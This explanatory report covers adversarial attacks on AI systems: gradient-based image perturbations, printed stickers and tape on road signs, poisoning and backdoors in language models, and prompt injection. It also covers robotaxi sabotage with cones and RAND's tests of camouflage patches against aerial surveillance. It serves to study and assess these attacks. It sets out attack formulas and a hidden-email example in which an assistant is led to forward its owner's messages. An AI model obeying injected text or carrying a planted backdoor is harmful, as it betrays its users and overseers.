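# Attacks on AI systems as weapons: what adversaries can do, how this differs from hacking, and what it costs

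## What an attack on an AI system is and how it works

An attack on an AI system is manipulation intended to make the system malfunction in a way that serves the attacker. The attacker can do this without breaking into a computer, for example by placing a printed pattern in front of a camera, putting a line of text on a web page, or adding false examples to the data the system learns from. Possible targets include cars, surveillance cameras, weapons, chatbots and software agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf.

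The standard definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical standards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, defines the attacks by their method, which is to "exploit the statistical, data-based nature" of systems that learn from examples. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that statistical spam filters had this weakness. In 2013, two other groups independently found an efficient way to exploit it in neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI.

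Attacking an AI system is different from using AI to hack. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails or search a program for flaws is using AI as a tool against an ordinary target. Breaking into the servers that run a model is an ordinary cyber operation, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to older cybersecurity taxonomies. A single incident can combine these kinds of attack, for instance when an intruder gets in with a stolen password and then manipulates an AI agent on the inside.

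*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the term "AI attack". Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the term his "only quibble" in an otherwise friendly comment, published by Boston Global Forum as *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019). He pointed out that security researchers use the term "adversarial learning", so a reader who searches for "AI attack" will miss their work. The term also sounds like an attack by an AI. The usual technical name is "adversarial attack".

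### The boundary and how to cross it

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, or score, is above zero, the classifier might output "vehicle", and if it is below zero, "no vehicle".

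In training, the developer supplies labelled examples, and a procedure gradually adjusts the weights until pictures of vehicles score above zero and the rest score below. Each picture is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has inputs, and the points that score exactly zero form a boundary through that space. The examples determine where the boundary runs only in the parts of the space they occupy, so the model is more likely to misread a picture that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples in its training data.

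Suppose a linear classifier of this sort has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A certain picture scores +0.8, so the output is "vehicle". The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.8 to −0.2, and the output flips to "no vehicle".

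The attack works because of the direction of the changes. If the attacker had chosen the direction for each input by tossing a coin, the effects would mostly have cancelled out and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against a much fainter, deliberately chosen change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalizes this argument. If a model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to ε*mn*. This maximum grows with *n* even when ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size as before, a change of 0.0001 per input would have changed the classification of the picture above.

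A formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) implies that, for a picture to just reach the boundary, each input must change by the picture's score divided by the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. In the example, that is 0.8 / 100, or 0.008 per input. The change is small because 0.8 is a small score for this classifier. If half the weights are positive, scores can run from −50 to +50, but an ordinary picture scores near zero because its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

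Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the altered ones. They changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

### From straight lines to neural networks

A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them. Its boundary bends, and no single list of weights shows which way to push each pixel. Calculus gives a local substitute, the gradient, which tells for each pixel whether a slight increase would make the model's error larger or smaller. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, needs only the direction:

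$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. *J* measures the model's error, which training is meant to reduce, and ∇ₓ*J* is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker adds η to the picture, which changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. A developer trains the model by adjusting the weights to lower the error while the pictures stay fixed. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the error. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

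The method changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda. It did so with ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Another network, tested on handwritten digits with the larger limit of 0.25, got 89.4% of the altered images wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an answer is safe.

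In the same experiments, training the network on digits with random noise barely helped as a defence, and its error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with the correct labels, cut the rate to 17.9%. It remains one of the few defences that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues still consider it an open problem to build a model that resists such attacks without losing accuracy.

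Researchers disagree about why tiny changes to a picture work so well against networks that are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following a network's output along the straight line from a normal picture to its altered version. If the linear account were right, both pictures would lie in a single stretch where the network acts as a weighted sum. They lay in different stretches, and the network's output bent more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the linear argument explains how tiny changes can add up, but it poorly describes what happens inside a deep network.

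Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training data contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people do not notice. A model trained for accuracy learns these patterns, and the attacker changes them while leaving alone the ones that people use. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave a geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For one simple artificial dataset, they proved that the average input can lie only a limited distance from the nearest mistake, and that this limit depends on the error rate and holds for any model. On that dataset, even a very accurate model has errors close to almost every input. Whether the result applies to photographs is uncertain.

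These accounts need not exclude each other. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use such faint patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. The distinction matters to an attacker because two models trained on similar data may well share the patterns, but there is little reason to expect a bug in one model to appear in another.

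### Patterns that survive a camera

A change of 0.007 per pixel works when the attacker controls the image file. The effect often disappears if someone prints the picture and photographs it from a slightly different angle. An attack in the physical world has to work from many positions, in changing light, and despite the noise a camera adds.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by building the variation into the calculation. They looked for the altered surface *x′* that gives the largest value of

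$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

*T* is a range of viewing conditions, and *t* is one condition drawn from it at random, such as a distance, an angle or a level of light. *P* is the probability that the model gives to *y\**, the label the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over the draws. The second term subtracts a penalty for visible changes to the original surface *x*, where *d* measures the difference and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, a computer renders the object under a batch of random conditions, calculates which adjustment to the surface would raise the average, makes that adjustment, and repeats the process with new conditions.

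The team 3D-printed a turtle with such a surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball made to pass for an espresso was less effective and was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs. An attack that works under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change.

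Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, whose stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, adapted the idea to objects that already exist. They looked for the pattern δ that gives the smallest value of

$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

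The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen parts of the object, because an attacker cannot repaint the whole background of a street. The first term keeps the pattern small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the model's output *f*θ is from the label the attacker wants, averaged over many images *xᵢ* of the object, including real photographs. *Tᵢ* turns and stretches the pattern to fit each view. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision system misread the scene around it.

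### What the attacker has to know

Both physical formulas and the fast gradient sign method require the model's gradient. An attack by someone with full knowledge of the target model is a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues made a white-box attack on Inception-v3, a published classifier whose gradients anyone with a copy can compute.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. For example, an attacker might upload slightly different pictures to a commercial image-recognition service and note when the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For instance, the attacker may know a model's design but not have its weights.

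The attacker can often skip the queries, because an adversarial example built on one model frequently works on another, which researchers call transfer. The attacker carries out a white-box attack on a substitute model, then uses the result against the real target. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an altered picture of a dog led commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to describe tools.

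Transfer is less reliable than direct access. In *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on models that guide robots, the success rates of two methods fell by roughly 20% and 30% when the attackers no longer had partial knowledge of the target. Newer models can also be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked small OpenAI models whether an altered picture and text matched. One established attack succeeded about 69% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and 33% against GPT-5 Nano.

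But attack methods are improving too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a transfer attack on five commercial models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, against about 45% for the best earlier method. The studies use different tasks and measures of success, so their percentages can't be used to plot a trend, but they show that keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection. In all of these tests the attacker could edit the image file, which is easier than making a physical pattern that still works when a camera captures it.

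### Corrupting what a system learns

The attacks described so far are input attacks, which change what a finished system receives but not the system itself. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the data or process the system learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails, trying to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Systems that keep learning from the public are the obvious targets, because anyone can add to their training data.

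Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developers can usually spot in routine tests. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so tests on ordinary inputs would not reveal it. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images. The finished classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture that contained the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. However, the attacker has to act twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to present the trigger.

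In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed as models and their training sets grew. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text needed was much smaller. An attacker who can place enough poisoned documents on the web to backdoor a small model could therefore backdoor a larger one with about the same number.

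### Text that a model takes for an order

Language models made possible a kind of input attack, called prompt injection, that needs no calculation. An attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. For instance, a hidden sentence in an email might cause an AI assistant to forward its owner's other messages to a stranger.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with nothing that firmly separates instructions from quoted material. An ordinary program can keep its commands separate from its data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the user types the injected text, from indirect injection, in which a third party plants it in a document, message or website. The victim of an indirect injection is often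 the user, who may never see the text.

Direct prompting attacks include the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to bypass its restrictions, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a role-play. Most people write jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have used the gradient to compute strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply. Some strings built on freely downloadable models also work on closed commercial ones.

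### What depends on AI, and what an attacker wants from it

Comiter writes that attackers aim to cause damage, hide something, or make people lose faith in the system. NIST's taxonomy adds stealing information. Which of these aims matters depends on what the system does.

Attackers would target a self-driving car mainly to cause damage, because a misread sign or lane marking can cause a crash. They are more likely to seek concealment when they attack aerial surveillance, weapons that pick out targets by camera, or filters that stop malware and phishing. An attack on an industrial plant can serve both aims. Some plants use AI to detect tampering with their sensors, and operators retrain these detectors as the equipment ages. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can hide a later, physically destructive attack.

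Theft is the likely motive where AI guards money or handles private records. Medical models may reveal details of the patients in their training data, and a hijacked agent can copy any files it can open. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Attackers may also aim to make people lose trust in a system. If a security camera raises the alarm at every stray cat, its operators may switch it off, and a real intruder can then walk in.

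Criminals do not always need mathematical methods to fool an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred their images, apparently without computing gradients.

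## Tape on a stop sign: attacks on self-driving cars

In the introduction to his 2019 report, Comiter claimed that a terrorist could paralyse a city's traffic with just $1.50 worth of tape and "a good pair of walking shoes". A few small pieces of tape on a stop sign would make a self-driving car mistake it for a green light. Doing this at one quiet intersection would cause an accident, and doing it at the busiest intersections of major cities would bring the transport system to a halt.

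Comiter's footnote cites an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, which showed that stickers can make a model misread a stop sign. But the experiment did not involve a self-driving car, and the model never mistook the sign for a green light. Later researchers tried the same idea on cars that people can buy, with mixed results.

### The stop sign experiment

Eykholt's team built two road-sign classifiers. The team trained the first on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of US road sign images, and it labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The second, trained on a German collection called GTSRB, scored 95.7%. The team had no German stop signs to put up, so it replaced the ones in the German data with American ones. Both models could only label a picture as a type of road sign, so neither could label one as a green light.

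The team computed the stickers in a white-box attack on these classifiers. A first calculation could change any part of the sign but favoured changing only a few parts, which revealed the areas that most affected the answer. A second calculation kept the pattern within those areas. The team made the stickers look like graffiti because people are used to seeing it on signs and ignore it.

The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and ran the model on every tenth frame. The percentages below show how often the model gave exactly the label the researchers wanted.

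| What the team put on the stop sign | Classifier | Misread as | Standing still | Driving past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of an altered sign | US | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that spelled words | US | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | US | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

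Some of these results were close. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the US classifier gave the sign with the abstract stickers a 37% probability of being "speed limit 45" and a 31% probability of being "stop".

A person also cropped every picture around the sign before it went to the classifier, which doesn't happen in a car. When the team used a random crop that contained most of the sign, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the US model and 60% on the German one, though the models still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A car needs a detector, a model that first finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of their experiment, but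 they reported that an improved version of their method later fooled one.

The difference between Comiter's "green light" and a speed limit sign matters, even though a car that misses a stop sign can crash either way. A green light means that crossing traffic has to stop. A speed limit sign doesn't indicate who goes first, so a car that mistakes the stop sign for one still has reason to look out for other vehicles. Other retellings also exaggerated the experiment. In 2019, for example, MIT Technology Review wrote that the stickers had tricked a self-driving car.

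The $1.50 covers only the tape. The attacker also has to work out where to put it, which in this experiment required a copy of the model.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

In 2020, the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work on a camera made by Mobileye, whose cameras were by then in more than 40 million vehicles. McAfee's researchers first put stickers on stop signs, which made a classifier connected to a webcam identify them as "added lane" signs. They then gave up on stop signs because cars on the market did not yet use them to control braking or anything else. If so, Comiter's tape would have affected almost no cars when he wrote about it, apart from the few self-driving test vehicles.

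Some Teslas did use speed limit signs. The researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. They removed stickers to see how few the attack needed, and ended up with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, on the 3. The camera still read 85, and many people who looked at the sign did not notice the change. When the driver switched on adaptive cruise control by tapping its lever twice, the car set its target speed to 85 and began to accelerate, and the researchers braked long before it reached that speed.

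Tape did make a real car drive dangerously. The final version of the attack relied little on machine learning, since the strip simply changed the shape of a digit. It also depended on that cruise control feature and on a driver who would let the car speed up. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee's test of it was very limited. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to recognise traffic signs at all. Mobileye responded, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2020), that self-driving cars would use data such as crowd-sourced maps as well as their sensors. A car with the correct limit on its map can at least detect that something is wrong when a sign in a 35 zone seems to read 85.

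Researchers had fooled a car on the market before McAfee did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed limit signs that the car consistently misread in real driving. The attack was black-box, and the researchers designed the changes to be hard for people to see. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), researchers projected a traffic sign from a drone, and a Mobileye driver-assistance unit issued a notification as if the sign were real.

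Lane markings are another target. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. They first tried to hide a lane line from Autopilot, and succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines, which made it good at recognising a line from fragments.

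That strength led the team to try the opposite attack. They stuck a few small stickers on the road surface at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tencent Keen argued that a car should ignore any line that leads into oncoming traffic. This check would catch the mistake when the car plans its route, so it would not require a better vision model. In another test, the team showed a computed pattern on a television screen near the car, and the windscreen wipers started in dry weather.

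Neither test required a break-in, though the team had already studied the car's software from the inside. In a separate experiment, the researchers broke in and steered the car with a gamepad. According to MIT Technology Review, a Tesla spokesperson said that an update had fixed the steering flaw and called the sticker attack unrealistic.

### How a car's memory protects it

Most of these tests used a single model of car, so they couldn't show how common the weakness was. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. The team took three published methods of using stickers to hide a sign from recognition software, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed the stickers on two freely available AI models. One car recognised only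 stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. The team drove each of the 30 resulting combinations of car, sign and attack three times on the roof of a parking structure.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of about 52% against unfamiliar models.

The other two combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car every time. One of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred to other research models less than 20% of the time. An attacker who knows nothing about a car's software can therefore succeed by luck, but can't easily tell in advance which cars the stickers will fool.

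Wang and colleagues then investigated why the rate was so low. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position, and kept them until they passed that spot.

This memory makes a sign hard to hide. A single clear view is enough for the car to store the sign, so the stickers have to work at every moment of the approach. A fake sign has to work only once, because the car will remember that too. If an attack has a chance *x* of working at any one moment, and the approach contains *m* moments at which the car could store a sign, then

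$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

With *x* at 50% and five such moments, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and gets a fake one accepted about 97% of the time. The formula is exact only if the moments are independent, and successive views of the same sticker are not, so the real gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

Earlier studies averaged the success rate over all frames, which doesn't show how success changes with distance. In a white-box test by Wang and colleagues, stickers like Eykholt's hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average. They worked in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with a memory would usually have detected the sign at close range, and Wang and colleagues put the chance of hiding it for the entire approach at 6.6%. For another method, which can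 either hide a sign or fake one, they estimated success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for faking against models the attacker had no access to.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. Speed also matters, because the number of moments *m* is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it needs to store a sign. At 30 mph, the cars would have had a sixth as many chances to recognise the sign as at the parking structure's 5 mph limit, so the stickers might work better on a road than they did on that roof.

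These results count especially against Comiter's scenario, because hiding a stop sign from a car is harder than making the car detect a fake one. Someone who wanted to hold up traffic might do better with a fake sign. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, but the drone projection and the false lane line show that commercial systems can respond to things that aren't there.

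### Stripes, torches and tape on the sensor

Black and white stripes can also make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, which could lead to a sudden manoeuvre or a collision, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The weakness affects stereo vision, which works out distance by finding the same point in the pictures from two cameras. Many points on a repeating pattern look alike, so the system can match the wrong ones.

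Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Stripes on an obstacle don't change how long a pulse takes to return, so lidar gives the car a second measurement to compare with the first. But researchers have attacked lidar too. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes how a group in Munich placed a special tape directly over a car's lidar or camera. Unlike someone who alters a road sign, this attacker has to touch each car they target.

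Another of Laskov's posts, *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (2026), recommends a review by Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone. Their examples include using a torch to make a 30 km/h sign pass for an 80 km/h one, which works differently from putting written orders for a language model on a sign. The failure of one sensor or model doesn't necessarily make the whole car fail. Only a test on a complete vehicle can show whether it does, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the attacks that had worked on separate models failed.

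### Knocking the sign over

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign would use computed stickers instead of putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Covering or removing the sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, from every angle and in any light. Stickers take effort and expertise and may still fail on the target car.

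Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that self-driving cars already have to cope with missing or misleading signs. The wind blows stop signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that can handle these situations safely should also cope with a stop sign that its camera misreads. For the same reason, the researchers saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny malicious changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

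The main reply to this objection is that a subtle change may go unnoticed for longer. Gilmer and colleagues conceded this and added that subtlety also makes the attack easier to deny. But they thought it was rarely essential, because they had looked for a real system where the attacker needed a change that nobody could see and had found no convincing example.

Being hard to notice could help an attack on a road a good deal. Every driver can see a stop sign lying on the ground, and somebody will eventually report it. A strip of tape that most people overlook could stay up much longer, and it would affect only the cars whose cameras misread it. Knocking a sign over also only removes information, so it can't raise a speed limit or lead a car into oncoming traffic. An attacker could put up a convincing forgery of another sign, but human drivers would see that too. The objection that an attacker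 could just knock the sign over is therefore strong against Comiter's stop sign and weaker against McAfee's speed limit sign or the false lane line.

There is no publicly documented case of someone maliciously altering a sign or lane marking on a public road to fool a car's AI. In 2020, McAfee thought an attacker could feasibly cause harm this way, but called its work "highly academic at this time". An attack could have gone unrecognised, since the tape would look like ordinary vandalism and the crash like a driver's mistake. But people with a grudge against self-driving cars have had years to try stickers, and the recorded attacks have used much cruder methods.

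### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group wanted to stop Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise from expanding in San Francisco. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, a disabled car stayed where it was until a technician came to reset it. A Mission Local (2023) reporter went out with four members of the group, who met at about 9:30 one evening with cones in their bicycle baskets and had reached their third and last car by 10:40.

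Like the stickers, the cone is an input attack, but it requires no computation. KQED asked Waymo and Cruise why it works, and neither company responded. It probably works because engineers program the cars to treat cones as the edge of a closed area, and a cone on the hood stays in front of the car wherever it goes. If so, the protesters were exploiting a safety rule that the companies could not remove without making the cars more dangerous around roadworks.

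Someone has to walk up to each car to stop it with a cone. An altered sign can be left unattended and could affect every vulnerable car that passes, which is the one clear advantage of Comiter's method. In 2023, though, San Francisco had few self-driving cars to attack. Waymo was running about 100 at a time, and Cruise ran 300 at night and 100 by day until the state made it halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. A stopped robotaxi can also block other traffic. That July, Safe Street Rebel posted about two Cruise cars that had stalled at opposite ends of a block, trapping other drivers between them. The protest did not stop California's regulators from voting 3 to 1 in August to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

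Traffic cones could still stop a self-driving car in 2026. Since Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September, one man has stopped its cars about 30 times. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he pulls up in front of a robotaxi in a Toyota Corolla, hems it in with cones and throws eggs at it. His motive is unknown, but *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) notes that the Corolla belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. The district attorney's office has not brought charges because it found no damage and so did not believe he had committed a crime. Waymo puts its losses at roughly $2,000. Its cars cover about 4 million driverless miles a week (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*), so the man is a nuisance to the company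 but does not threaten its service.

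## Hiding a vehicle from aerial surveillance: the RAND experiments

Armed forces collect more aerial video and images than people can watch, and they want AI to search them. An enemy could try to hide a vehicle from the AI with a roof pattern that a detector would misread, though a person would notice it at once. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, examined how practical this is. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers implied, because such attacks are hard to design and deploy, and ordinary methods of concealment are often cheaper and more effective.

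### One asset and three kinds of sensor

The study imagines a near-future conflict in which the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with three kinds of sensor. Cameras take ordinary pictures and video. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar pulses it sends out as it moves, so it works at night and through vegetation. Signals intelligence, in this scenario, means intercepting the enemy's voice messages. AI models analyse the three feeds, another system combines their detections, and people check whatever the AI finds.

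People check only the AI's positive detections, so they never look at an object it misses. The enemy can exploit this by concealing the asset. It can also put out decoys, which would cause so many false alarms that the reviewers start to ignore the AI. Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment and left decoys for later work.

The researchers also assumed that the enemy had to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle or the sound of a transmission. To alter the pixels after the camera records them, the enemy would have to break into the US military's network, where it could launch more destructive attacks. This is a reasonable way to narrow a study, but an intruder might still target the AI. As the researchers noted, someone inside the network could subtly alter the data and keep their access, and a spy may well prefer that to destroying something and being noticed.

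### What the enemy has to know

The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from information about the target model. The researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker without the model's weights had to design the altered pictures using a substitute model and rely on them to fool the target too.

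| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Even the black-box attack left the classifier little better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time among ten equally common objects. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

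This result fits poorly with the study's conclusion, which lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons attacks are impractical. An attacker who knew nothing about the model did only ten percentage points worse. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10's pictures are very alike, which makes a close substitute easy to train. An enemy who had to collect its own aerial images of US targets might do much worse, but the experiment didn't test that. The experiment also let the attacker edit every pixel, which the study's own scenario rules out.

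The team tried two defences. The first was to train three models on separate thirds of the data and keep two in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. Each model was weaker because it had less data to learn from, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. The second was to shuffle the pixels of each picture in a way the enemy could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

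### A Jeep under a drone

In the outdoor test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote desert property while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. On some runs, they put printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. They then ran three detectors on the video. The team had computed the patches with full knowledge of these detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

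The patches had reduced detection to nearly zero in an earlier digital trial, but the printed versions were much less effective. In footage from about 100 feet, they caused a detector to mark the Jeep as two objects, which would do little to stop a human reviewer from finding it. Above roughly that height, they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The two trials are hard to compare directly because the move outdoors changed the scene as well as the medium. In the digital trial, the team pasted the patches into the pictures the detectors had trained on. Two of the detectors had trained on satellite images of towns, and none had a category for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building, although all three located it in most of the frames that had no patch. Zhang and colleagues published sample frames from the flights but no detection rates, so it's unclear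 how well the patches worked below 100 feet.

Their explanation for the limit is sound, though. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much of a pattern a camera loses:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of coloured squares along one side of the patch, *s* is the length of that side, and *g* is the width of ground covered by one pixel. ρ is the number of squares that each pixel blends together in each direction. For a patch 2 metres wide with 256 squares along each side, and a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7. The patch then appears only about 36 pixels wide and loses any detail finer than a pixel.

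With the same lens, doubling the height doubles *g*, while a longer lens reduces it. The 100-foot limit therefore applies to one camera and one set of patches, and would differ with other equipment. The other side chooses the height, lens and angle, which makes the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended that the military analyse each image at several scales, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

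They also estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work in real surveillance, where an aircraft might film from 250 kilometres away. That would restrict the method to targets that rarely move. The researchers didn't show how they arrived at this size, and it must depend heavily on the camera. A lens that could show a vehicle in detail from that distance would also show some of the pattern on its roof.

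### Newer tests from the air

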